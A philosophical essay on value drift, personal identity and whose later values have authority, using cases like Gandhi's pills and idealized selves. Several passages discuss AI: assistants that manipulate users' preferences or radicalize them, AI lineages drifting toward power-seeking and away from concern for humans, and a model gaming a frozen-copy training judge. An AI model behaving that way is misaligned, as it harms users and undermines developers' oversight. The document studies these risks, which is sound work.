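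Transhumanists could keep reductionism and argue that survival matters anyway. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a six-sided solid with square faces. He says she should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably lose interest when he learns that it is ordinary quartz. Mark Johnston says that identity matters in everyday life, and that we may extend our self-concern to other people in bizarre cases such as fission. Weir answers that transhumanists are proposing exactly such bizarre cases.

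Even on David Lewis's view, caring about psychological continuity is not the same as caring about one's own survival. Lewis holds that two people share a body before it divides. His view seems to do better, because both people survive if a machine uploads their mind to two computers. But if someone later destroys one of the computers, one of the two people dies, although somebody psychologically continuous with her lives on in the other machine.

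Transhumanists could instead accept the further fact and use Chalmers's argument to show that it would survive uploading. Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego bricks, do the same work as neurons, but this answers the objection only if doing the same work is enough to preserve identity, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Friends and relatives would accept the upload as Dave, but this does not show that he survived because, as Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider have pointed out, they would also accept a perfect replica.

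The remaining option is to stop caring about survival and instead value the psychological continuities for their own sake. Weir thinks this is coherent but unlikely to attract many people. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy. He adds that people who do value the continuities have a reason to choose enhancements that change their psychology as little as possible.

Weir's dilemma is less damaging than he suggests. If reductionism is true, then ordinary ageing also gives people only continuity, and most of them still prefer it to dying. A transhumanist could say that uploading is no worse. But this reply works best for an upload that thinks and feels much as the person did before. It is a poor defence of the radical transformations that many transhumanists want, because continuity weakens as a person's psychology changes, whether or not she keeps her biological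 brain.

### Carrier and content

A person's values have a carrier, which is the brain or machine that realizes them, and a content, which is what they commit her to. Neuron replacement changes the carrier and keeps the content. Ines kept her brain and changed what she believed about war. Many of the cases in this debate differ in what changes and how quickly, counting the ship's design as its content:

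| Case | Carrier | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Ship of Theseus, gradual uploading | changes slowly | stays the same |
| Instantaneous replacement, scan-and-copy | changes at once | stays the same |
| Far end of Parfit's Psychological Spectrum | stays the same | changes at once |
| Far end of Parfit's Combined Spectrum | changes at once | changes at once |
| Ines's life | stays the same | changes slowly |

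The arguments about uploading concern the first two rows and do not apply to Ines. Chalmers can treat each replacement as harmless because the new circuit responds to every signal as the old neurons would have. A new value that passed the same test would lead to the same judgment as the old one in every situation, so it would hardly be a different value. Ines's belief that peacekeepers may shoot to protect a camp fails the test because it permits what her pacifism forbade. Her case is more like a ferry that a shipyard slowly refits as a gunboat. It may still be the same ship, but the islanders who relied on it have lost their ferry. A similar loss could occur if AI systems replaced human decision-makers one at a time and decided differently.

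Some changes in a person's outlook resemble the replacement of a plank. If Ines had come to base her pacifism on the suffering war causes instead of on scripture, she might still have opposed every war. Other changes preserve part of the old value. Someone who becomes more selective in her generosity has kept more of it than someone who stops giving altogether.

Chalmers briefly considers changes of content. He thinks that a person could survive a complete overhaul of her cognitive system if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. Ines easily meets this condition, so she survives. Otsuka would add that Ines at twenty has considerable reason to care about what happens to her at sixty, even if the two share few convictions, and that "because it's me" is a good explanation. Neither point gives her later values any authority over the trust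 she set up at twenty.

A value's authority depends much more on its content than on what carries it. Wiley and Koene think a person is like a novel, which remains one work however many copies exist. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that the leading theories of identity assume minds are not. Values are easier to think of as abstract than minds are, because two people can hold the same value.

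Suppose Ines has a twenty-year-old niece who holds every view Ines has abandoned. The niece corresponds to Hobbes's second ship, the one built from the original planks. She has her own life and owes none of her aunt's debts. But trustees who wanted to know how the young Ines would have spent the money would do better to ask the niece than the older Ines, unless the young Ines would have deferred to her older self's experience. Most people think the ship with the unbroken history has the better claim to be the ship of Theseus. When the question is who speaks for the young Ines, however, holding her views seems to matter more than an unbroken history.

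### What slowness adds

Since a slow change of values can replace as much as a fast one, any advantage of slowness must come from what a person does with the extra time. She could use it to notice the change. Dave cannot, because the robots have done their job properly only if he cannot tell the difference. Ines can notice that her opinions are changing, but small steps make this harder, because at forty-eight she is more likely to compare herself with the woman she was a year earlier than with the woman she was at twenty. Reading a letter she wrote at twenty might help her see the change better than another decade of gradual change would.

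She could also use the time to object. During a slow change she still has most of her old convictions, and she can act on them by arguing with colleagues, returning to her pacifist friends or turning down a job. Someone whose values change overnight cannot do this. Parfit's doubt about joining new parts to old ones is therefore less convincing for values than for neurons, because a person can reject a new opinion because of her other beliefs, and neurons have no comparable ability. But the slowness helps only if she uses it to question the change, which she cannot do if advertising shifts her values over thirty years without her noticing.

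Finally, time lets her integrate new values with old ones, much as Weber's new parts become incorporated. After a few years of defending armed peacekeepers, Ines may find that the view fits her other values, or that it has made her callous in ways she dislikes. If she still holds it after that, it is more securely her own than an opinion she adopted last week.

But integration does not protect the values Ines started with. In Weber's example, the parts are replaced so slowly that nearly all of them are old at any time, even after the last original is gone, because each new part comes to count as old. Similarly, by the time Ines considers sending weapons to an invaded country, she has believed for nine years that peacekeepers may shoot, and she judges the proposal partly by that now settled belief.

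## Chains of endorsed steps

Because endorsement is not transitive, Ines can approve of every step and still end up with values she would have rejected at the start. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, gives a small example of how this can happen without any confusion on the person's part. A consumer chooses among three baskets of goods, and her tastes adjust to whichever basket she has been consuming:

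- When she is used to A, she ranks B first, A second and C last.
- When she is used to B, she ranks C first, B second and A last.
- When she is used to C, she ranks A first, C second and B last.

Each of her rankings is consistent. She starts with A and gladly exchanges it for B. Once she is used to B, she gladly exchanges it for C, which she had at first ranked below A. If someone then offers her A again, she will take it and be back where she began, even though she saw each exchange as an improvement.

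Von Weizsäcker asks whether economists can still say that people become better off when their tastes change. He calls preferences adaptive if a person who prefers something new before getting used to it still prefers it afterwards. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after she moves there. The consumer's preferences are adaptive, yet she still goes in a circle. But von Weizsäcker proves that adaptive preferences rule out circles if the amounts of goods vary continuously, people always want more, and preferences meet a further regularity condition. Economists can then give every basket of goods a number, so that people can reach a basket with a higher number from one with a lower number through a series of improvements.

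A basket is not better for a person just because she can reach it. To close this gap, von Weizsäcker assumes that people will choose a series of improvements over staying put, even though they know their preferences will change, as long as they do not expect to end up back at the start. He considers this a weak assumption, and it probably is for consumption, since someone who expects to acquire a taste for better coffee has little reason to object. Moral values are different because a person can be horrified in advance by something she would come to approve of.

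### Gandhi and the pills

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discuss this problem using an imaginary Gandhi. *Preference stability* describes the simplest version, in which someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he thinks murder is bad and expects that he would commit murders if he took the pill. Anyone who chooses by her present aims has a similar reason to refuse a change that would defeat those aims. There are exceptions, such as a case imagined by the contributor erratio in which only Gandhi could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. If Gandhi cared only about how many people died, his own values might then favour taking the pill.

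*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Scott Alexander, 2012) divides the change into small steps. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He would still be a pacifist, very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again.

Suppose that Gandhi, after careful thought, would take five pills for $5 million, because he thinks 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he can be certain of still pursuing his pacifist ideals. After five pills, he is at 95 per cent and cares a little less about pacifism, so falling to 90 per cent would not seem a disaster to him. If at each stage he is comfortable with becoming up to 5 per cent more murderous than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he is murdering people.

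Alexander proposes fixing a stopping point in advance. He calls this a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which here means an arbitrary point that people come to treat as a special dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he did not trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. At 95 per cent he would be tempted to move the fence to 90, but the penalty would deter him.

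Both devices depend on values that the pills don't change. An oath restrains Gandhi only while he respects oaths, and the threat to his possessions works only while he wants to keep them. Ordinary value drift may weaken these values too. People also get around their own fences by considering one small step at a time. Alexander describes playing a computer game the night before work. He means to stop at midnight, but ten more minutes don't seem to matter then, or at 12:10. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* describes a parent who stops work when it is time to collect the children, but is sometimes in the middle of writing something.

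Gandhi's fence stops the change in values itself, which most people's fences can't do. At twenty, Ines could not have promised that a civil war wouldn't change her opinions. She could only restrict what she would do later, as the terms of her trust do. Such a restriction protects the cause of peace from her older self, but it also binds her after she has stopped believing in that cause. It may also slow the change a little, because people who keep acting on a value often keep the value.

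Another reply to Alexander is that if Gandhi can foresee that at 95 per cent he will want to go to 90, and at 90 to 85, he should treat taking the first pill as a decision to take them all. People give recovering alcoholics the same advice about a single drink. Alexander is reluctant to accept this reply, since it seems odd to turn down a million dollars over a change nobody would notice.

The reply is right to count whatever the first pill leads to as a reason against taking it. But that does not mean Gandhi should refuse, because his later selves can look ahead too. Suppose there are a hundred pills, each removing one percentage point of his original reluctance. At every stage Gandhi wants as much money as he can get without ending up more than five pills beyond where he is then, and he correctly predicts what he will do later. After 95 pills he would take the remaining five. After 94 he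 would refuse, because taking one more would lead him to take all six that remain. By the same reasoning he would stop at 88, at 82, and so on down to 10 and 4. The original Gandhi can safely take four pills without any oath, because he knows he will refuse the fifth.

This result depends on the exact number of pills. With 102 pills instead of 100, the stopping points would be at 96, 90 and so on down to 0, and Gandhi should refuse even the first pill. Nobody knows how many changes of mind a life will contain, so real people cannot work backwards from the last one. Looking more than one step ahead would still help them, but a fence requires much less foresight.

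### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the direction of the steps. It represents a person's values as an arrow in a plane and defines the agreement between two sets of values as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Agreement is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each step turns the arrow by 3 degrees, so the agreement between neighbouring stages is always 0.9986.

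If every turn is to the left, agreement with the starting values is the cosine of the total angle turned, which grows by three degrees with each step. Agreement falls to 0 after 30 steps and to −1 after 60, when the person holds the exact opposite of her original values. If left and right turns are independent and equally likely, they tend to cancel out. Each step then multiplies the expected agreement by 0.9986, so it is about 0.92 after 60 steps.

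The model can also include the direct links, such as memories and intentions, that make up psychological connectedness. Suppose 98 per cent of these links survive each step and nothing restores the lost ones.

| Steps | Agreement, all turns to the left | Expected agreement, random turns | Direct links remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9986 | 0.9986 | 98% |
| 15 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 74% |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 72% |
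| 30 | 0 | 0.96 | 55% |
| 35 | −0.26 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 50 | −0.87 | 0.93 | 36% |
| 60 | −1 | 0.92 | 30% |

Half of the links are gone by the 35th step, whichever way the person's values change. After 60 steps, 30 per cent remain, whether those values have reversed or hardly moved.

Values can move a long way even if the steps do not all go in the same direction. If three turns in four are to the left, the average drift is only 1.5 degrees a step, but after 60 steps it reaches about 90 degrees, where expected agreement is roughly zero. Someone who knows only that she will revise her values many times therefore has no particular reason for alarm, but she does if something keeps pushing her the same way, as may have happened to Ines, who moved towards accepting force every time.

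*Value drift threat models* describes how values could drift in one direction across a series of AI systems, each of which builds its successor. Skill at building tools and gaining power is useful for almost any purpose, so each system is likely to pass it on. Concern for humans lacks this advantage, and each successor may understand it slightly differently. After enough generations, only the generally useful traits may remain. The scenario is speculative, but it gives a reason to doubt that the changes would cancel out.

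Suppose the person at the start will accept later values only if their agreement with hers is at least 0.7. If all the turns are to the left, she accepts the values at step 15, where agreement is 0.707, and refuses those at step 16, where it is 0.669. The sixteenth turn is the same size as the first, and the person at step 15 sees nothing wrong with it.

*Mahatma Armstrong* (Stuart Armstrong, 2013) describes a man who wants to become more altruistic. He extends equal concern to all sentient creatures, then to all living things, and eventually to lifeless objects. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that he would show the sequence to an AI as an example of how not to work out what someone wants. He imagined the AI asking him to name the first forbidden transition and to state a general rule against it. One reader chose the first transition, arguing that it would be a remarkable coincidence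 to get several steps right without understanding them. Another chose the last, saying that it was plainly wrong and that the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them.

The kind of rule Yudkowsky's imaginary AI wants may not exist in the worked example if the rule has to identify a bad step by examining that step alone. The sixteenth turn is unacceptable only because of where the series began.

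### Four tests of approval

There are at least four possible answers to the question of whose approval should count. In the table, "steps allowed" applies to the worked example when every turn is to the left and each person who has to approve requires agreement of at least 0.7.

| Who must approve | Steps allowed | What the test permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate predecessor | All 60 | Any destination within reach of small steps | The result may be the opposite of the original values |
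| The starting self | 15 | Any result that the original values can accept | It may block learning |
| The final self, looking back | All 60 | Any change that leaves the person content with it | The approval may certify itself |
| Every earlier self | 15 | Only results that no earlier stage rejects | It may block nearly everything, including recovery from a mistake |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine a closely related problem: which preferences an AI assistant should serve when its user's preferences change and the assistant can influence them. In their model, the user can be in any of several states of mind, and she would score the assistant's actions differently in each. They compare eight rules for making this choice and find that each rule either leads to undesirable influence or makes the assistant too cautious,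 even if the assistant knows exactly what the user would want in every state.

Under one rule, the assistant considers only the next step and tries to please the user as she is now, much as each step in a chain of endorsed steps satisfies the self that precedes it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which users enjoy when it appears but which leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender system that considers only the next step always supplies clickbait. A system that planned further ahead would avoid it, but would also have time to change what people want, which creates other risks.

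Armstrong suggests a way to check a chain of self-approved changes for hidden influence. If people with very different starting values all end up with one of a few sets of values, the process has determined the outcome more than their starting values have. Others reply that those final values might be the correct ones, or that there may be few sets of values people would be satisfied to stop at. We can't tell from convergence alone which explanation is right, but it weakens the claim that a person's final values are her own because they grew out of the ones she started with.

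#### The final self's approval

People usually understand things better in hindsight, which is the case for asking the final self. But a change of values can itself make a person approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with her fast food and approves of everything the assistant did, though the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

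Von Weizsäcker's theory suggests that the problem is common. If people tend to prefer what they have grown used to, their approval of a change in hindsight is weak evidence that the change was good. Anyone who reasons "I'll be glad I did it", a thought Harman (2009) discusses in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, should therefore also consider how glad they would be if they hadn't done it. Ines at sixty is glad that she gave up pacifism, but she might have been just as glad to have kept it. Her gladness counts in favour of the change only if the woman she would otherwise have become would have been less satisfied with her own choice.

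The final self's judgment is more useful for rejecting changes than for certifying them, because people tend to think well of changes they have grown used to. Someone who still regrets such a change has overcome that tendency, so their regret is better evidence than approval would be. *Value drift threat models* adds that an AI system might notice its own values drifting and call the drift correct moral reasoning. People describe the process that led their societies to condemn slavery in the same way. They are surely right about slavery, but not because they now approve of the change.

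#### The starting self's veto

The starting self's values provide a fixed standard. *Fake alignment till you make alignment* argues that people can improve themselves by acting as if they had already succeeded, but only if they keep their measure of success fixed. Someone learning to whittle may begin with unjustified confidence and become good through practice. But if he carves something crude and decides that this is what good whittling looks like, he has only fooled himself. Under this test, Gandhi stops at 95 per cent, and Ines at sixty cannot speak for her twenty-year-old self.

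A fixed standard is much less attractive if the original values were bad. Carroll and colleagues consider Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him the right material. A system that follows his original preferences leaves him alone if he starts with ordinary views. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps feeding him conspiracies and tries to draw him back in if he recovers. A reader of Armstrong's post made the same objection about racism. A committed racist would never accept a version of his values that better information and fewer biases had rid of racism, so his veto would prevent the change he most needed. Another reader compared using the veto to children looking for a way to avoid growing up after learning that adults care more about work and less about play.

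In the same discussion, Lukas Gloor denied that the person at the start should have a vote before going through the arguments. He imagined an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. This man rejects the conclusion because he has false beliefs about the world. Gloor is right that the man's refusal shows little about what his values imply. But going through the arguments may change his values as well as his factual beliefs, and then the person who votes is no longer the person whose veto was in question.

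Readers of Armstrong's post suggested two compromises. One was to stage a debate between the first self and the last, and to accept the last self's values if the first self was convinced. This would require a way to tell persuasion from manipulation. The other was to have an AI act for a person on values at most two or three steps from her current ones, and to let her raise the limit later. In the worked example, three steps would turn her values by only 9 degrees. But if she can raise the limit after her values have changed, she is in the same position as Gandhi at 95 per cent, who would like to move the fence to 90.

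The starting self may do better to approve ways of changing her mind than to approve particular conclusions. At twenty, Ines might agree to defer to whatever she came to believe after seeing a war for herself, but not to opinions she picked up from colleagues at a ministry. Her veto would then block less learning. She would also give up some control, because a good way of changing her mind could still lead her to a conclusion she would have refused.

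Applying the starting self's standard can also make the later self miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant encourages him to become one. He hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps pushing him to write because it still judges his life by his earlier ambition.

#### Approval by every earlier self

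When values always move in the same direction, the starting self is the first to object, so giving the other earlier selves a veto changes nothing. Their vetoes matter when values double back. Suppose someone's arrow turns ten steps to the left and then starts turning right. The starting self would allow her to go fifteen steps to the right of where she began. The self at the leftmost point would allow only five, because five steps right of the start is already fifteen steps from the leftmost point.

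If every earlier self must approve a change, a brief phase can therefore restrict the rest of a life. If a woman joined a cult at nineteen and left at twenty, her nineteen-year-old self would have to approve of her leaving, and would not. Requiring unanimity can preserve earlier selves' mistakes as well as their insights.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more demanding rule. Their assistant may follow a plan only if, in every state of mind she could reach, the user would consider it at least as good as no help. When several plans qualify, the assistant picks one that cannot be improved for one of these possible selves without making things worse for another. The rule allows influence that all of these selves accept, but in Bob's case the only plan that qualifies is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept this caution or decide which kinds of influence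 are legitimate.

### A frozen copy as judge

*Consent-Based RL*, a 2026 proposal on LessWrong, applies the starting self's veto to AI training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward function is flawed, training can reinforce behaviour that the model would originally have rejected. In the proposal's example, a model learning to make fast deliveries cuts across a kerb while exploring, runs over pedestrians and arrives sooner. Ordinary training would make it more likely to do this again.

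Under the proposal, a language model reviews the record of each attempt and decides whether it may be used for training. The developers use an unchanging copy of the model from the start of the process as the reviewer, because the standards of the model in training could drift along with its behaviour. They can also save copies from later stages and have them review the same records. If the original and a later copy disagree, a person examines the case and tries to find out what changed between them.

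The frozen judge differs from whole-path endorsement in that it approves individual pieces of behaviour, not the model that results from training on all of them. If the model's conduct becomes unacceptable, the judge should start rejecting it, much as the starting self refuses step 16. But the judge may miss changes that don't show in any single record. *Consent-Based RL* discusses how harmless-looking behaviour could gradually give a model a bad character. It suggests asking the judge to predict which character traits each record would reinforce, then checking the predictions against the trained model. To apply the starting self's test in full, developers would also need the original copy to assess the later model as a whole.

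Another difficulty is that the judge may not know what the model has learned. Suppose the delivery model hits a box that it has learned contains a person. The original copy, which has not learned this, approves, and the model learns that it may hit people in boxes. Copies from intermediate stages would help only if one of them had learned about the person but was not yet willing to hit the box. One conjecture in the proposal is that a well-aligned model would still object to its own behaviour, as smokers often disapprove of smoking, so its disagreement with the original would reveal the problem. A second suggestion is to train the original to predict what happens in the new environment, so that it acquires the new concepts without being rewarded for the new behaviour. That would reduce the judge's ignorance, but the judge would no longer be completely fixed.

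Commenters on the proposal worried that the model would learn to produce whatever looks good to the judge. A delivery robot has few ways to do this, but a language model could learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. The extra reviewing would also make training more expensive at first, though *Consent-Based RL* predicts that better training data would eventually make up for this.

The proposal also assumes that the original model has good values. A comment on *Fake alignment till you make alignment* recommends starting consent-based training only after other methods have made the model reliably good. Otherwise the frozen copy would be like Bob in the case where he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, and the training would protect the values that most needed to change.

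## Idealized selves

Each of the judges considered so far is poorly placed to decide. Ines at twenty has never seen a war, and Ines at sixty has got used to planning for them. Some philosophers appeal instead to a hypothetical judge, the person someone would be if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without error. If this idealized self's wishes settled what was good for Ines, or what she should value, Ines could be wrong at both ages.

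### Full-information accounts

According to the simplest desire-based theory of a person's good, whatever she desires is good for her. An obvious problem is that someone may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects (Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). Full-information accounts still base a person's good on desires, but on the ones she would have if she knew such effects.

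In Richard Brandt's version, a desire is rational if it would survive vivid exposure to all the relevant information that the science of the time could provide. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) explains, the person must take in the information while alert, in detail and without doubting it, more than once if necessary. Her good consists in the satisfaction of the desires that remain. But science may not have discovered every fact that matters to her, and she may be unable to take in all the facts it has.

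Peter Railton's account removes both limits. He imagines a version of the person who is fully and vividly informed and makes no mistakes in reasoning, and asks what this informed self would want the actual person to want. Shemmer's example of an uneducated labourer shows why Railton doesn't ask what the informed self would want for himself. If the labourer's informed self had learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems, he would want to spend his own evenings on difficult proofs, but that has little bearing on what would make a good life for the labourer. Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser who considers the actual person's situation rather than as a model to copy.

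These are theories of well-being, and a person's values may concern much more than her own well-being. Still, they try to correct a person without imposing someone else's standards, which a theory of authority over values must also do. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based theories to the intuition that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. The approach still has supporters, including Fumagalli in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

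If a fully informed Ines would agree with Ines at sixty, the older Ines could say that she holds the values her younger self would have held if she had known more about war. This would be a much better defence than a chain of approvals, provided the informed self has authority for Ines at twenty.

### Rosati's and Loeb's objections

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and that becoming fully informed could break this connection. In a review, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self must empathize with her friends to understand how they feel, but if the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what this adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees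 no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to.

Such a person could object that the informed self is not really her. Rosati does not think this objection is decisive, because an idealized self might have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense. As Shemmer reports her view, it would be enough for the idealized self's standpoint to answer the concerns that made the person look for a better-informed view. But Rosati adds that becoming fully informed would change someone's personality so much that we cannot be sure the new traits would be good. For example, someone who had fully grasped what it is like to enjoy cruelty might start to enjoy it herself.

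Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. On this view, Ines's wish to be someone who would never kill counts even when she is angry enough to want to. The reply works for ideals a person already has, but not for those she would acquire only by becoming fully informed.

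Rosati then argues that the idea of a fully informed adviser is incoherent. Choosing between peach and licorice ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating one flavour does not change a person's taste for the other. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would need a personality so changeable that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

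Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept an account that required only as much knowledge as the person can have. Ines learned about war in a way that was open to her at twenty, so Rosati's objections do not rule out the claim that she was better informed at twenty-eight, after a year of relief work.

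Don Loeb, as summarized by MIT OpenCourseWare, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. A theory should make a person's good depend on both her own desires and the facts, including facts she could never absorb. Brandt's theory meets the first requirement well because it concerns how she would respond to more information, but it leaves out whatever she could not take in. Railton's theory allows for all the facts but relies on the desires of an improved self, so it loses much of the advantage of basing her good on desire, which was to explain why she is motivated to pursue it.

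### Advice that the actual person could accept

One reply is to let the informed self recommend only what it could justify to the actual person. Shemmer reaches this condition by asking what Railton's adviser could sensibly want. Suppose a man is about to drink a glass of bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, thinking it is gin. His informed self wants him not to want it. But if his desire vanished for no reason he could understand, that would be a strange break in his psychology, and no reasonable adviser would want it for him. The adviser might imagine that the man already has all the information, but then it would be advising another fully informed self. It could instead suppose that the man simply hears what it wants for him, but it would still need some standard for deciding what to want.

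Shemmer concludes that the adviser should want the man to have only desires that it could justify to him, or to someone he has good reason to trust. Advice that it could not justify even in principle would be an imposition. If the glass contained petrol, the adviser could justify its advice, since the man wants to live and someone could prove to him that the glass contained petrol.

Matters of taste are harder. Suppose the man has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. The experience caused this preference, but it doesn't give the man a reason to share the preference unless it bears on something he already wants. If his informed self reports that a mango gives the same delight as his favourite dessert, nobody can check that claim. The informed self's tastes may also change with new experiences, so advice based on them would be unstable. Its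 advice would therefore have to rest on the man's existing aims, or aims he has good reason to adopt, and on information that others could verify.

Shemmer thinks this is too little for a theory of well-being. He imagines a man who hates gay people. The man's informed self spends two weeks on an island with a gay man and loses his prejudices. Most readers would agree with the informed self that the bigot would be better off if he changed too. But the bigot would conclude that the island had driven his informed self mad, and nobody he has reason to trust could show him otherwise. Shemmer concludes that we must either give up this analysis of well-being or revise our intuitions about such cases.

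The condition is more plausible as an account of who may speak for someone. If the bigot left his money to a campaign against gay rights, his informed self might do far more good by giving it to a gay charity, but that would not carry out the bigot's wishes. We can think the bigot should change without claiming that he already wanted to.

For Ines, a lot depends on why she was a pacifist. If at twenty she opposed armed peacekeepers because she thought they always cost more lives than they saved, an adviser could show her evidence that they had saved a refugee camp. If she thought killing was wrong whatever it prevented, this evidence would give her no reason to change her mind.

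### A Joe the size of a galaxy

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines a more general view, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealization procedure. The attitudes might be desires or judgments, and the procedure might involve full information, vivid imagination or long reflection. The words "and because" mean that these attitudes make the thing valuable relative to her, rather than reflecting an improved ability to detect values that exist independently of her.

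The view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what they should value even if there are no independent moral facts. One of Carlsmith's characters wants his puppy to be happy, unaware that it is an unconscious robot. Another is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and would reject her enthusiasm if she realized this. A third plans to buy a piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Only the first is making a straightforward factual mistake about how to get what he wants. In the other two cases, the procedure must specify which of the person's conflicting attitudes should take priority.

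Choosing an idealization procedure would be easier if people's values were stored in one place in their brains. An engineer could make a robot more intelligent without changing its goal if the goal were stored that way, but human values are mixed up with habits, beliefs and feelings. On Carlsmith's definition, the procedure determines what a person's values are, so nobody can choose a procedure by first identifying those values and then checking that the procedure preserves them.

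Carlsmith then asks what full information would involve. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which are computing something that no human concept describes. The giant Joe says it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but thinks it probably isn't conscious. He tells the present Joe that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, the present Joe would agree if he went through the same procedure, but he cannot tell whether the giant Joe has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

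Carlsmith notes that the giant Joe may not be the same person as him, but doubts that this matters to the theory, since psychological continuity might be enough. On Parfit's view, continuity could give the present Joe a reason to care about the giant Joe. But continuity can survive the loss of all a person's original values, so it does not establish that the giant Joe's values have authority for the present Joe. Carlsmith's doubts about trusting the giant Joe remain.

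The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and that afterwards she would be glad to have read it. She could regard the book as brainwashing or as a source of insight. One test for brainwashing is whether the method of persuasion would have worked equally well for any other message, as a hypnotic pattern might. But people would also have become attached to any other town they had grown up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel might not count as brainwashing under this test, because it persuades people through what it says.

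### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right procedure. One procedure might be correct whatever the person's attitudes, or the right one might depend on her actual attitudes or on those she would have if she were idealized.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that is correct for everyone, because someone who knows all the facts has nothing left to learn and so no reason to wait before deciding. But it isn't clear why a being with full information should speak for the creature it came from. Before putting down a dog, we would not think we had to consult a galaxy-sized intelligence that had once been a dog. The result might also depend on the order in which the person learned the facts, just as someone who meets a partner who loves the Stoics and moves to another state with her may end up with views he would not otherwise have held.

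Facts alone also do not tell a person how to resolve conflicts between things she values for their own sake. A designer could add that she should decide with empathy, or in a calm mood, but someone has to decide that empathy and calm improve her judgment. Philosophers who want reason to resolve more of these conflicts still disagree about how it could. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier book's answer to whether people can rationally criticize such basic desires, and argues that the nature of agency offers a more promising one.

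Choosing the procedure for reflection by the person's actual attitudes would explain why the procedure was hers. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about everything else. Telling her to settle the matter by her preferred method is then like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to choose one by voting under the best system. It is also unclear why her views about reflection should overrule her other values. If following her preferred method meant abandoning something she cherished, she might reasonably question the method. Some people would also choose procedures that preserved their ignorance, and this could not count as a mistake under a theory that treated their choice as final.

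Appealing to what these people would choose if they were idealized is circular unless someone has already specified how to idealize them. We could require that those who went through a procedure would choose it again, but brainwashing could pass that test, just as it could win the final self's approval. Adding more checks only delays the problem. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought about every step for a thousand years, he could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why they didn't have a billion years.

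Different procedures might lead to the same values, which would make the choice between them less important. Even if they don't, the values they lead to may overlap. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, and he can treat that as a good reason not to. Ines would get less guidance from such agreement, because some of her idealized selves might remain pacifists while others might defend striking first.

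One reader of the essay argued that even the hope of convergence does not give everyone the same reason to defer. People who are unsure what they value have little to lose by following a procedure, but people with firm convictions could lose something they think is worth fighting for. At twenty, Ines has firm convictions.

Carlsmith concludes that people cannot simply discover which idealized self has authority. They must partly choose which processes and hypothetical people to trust, and how much. A friend of his was upset to think that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

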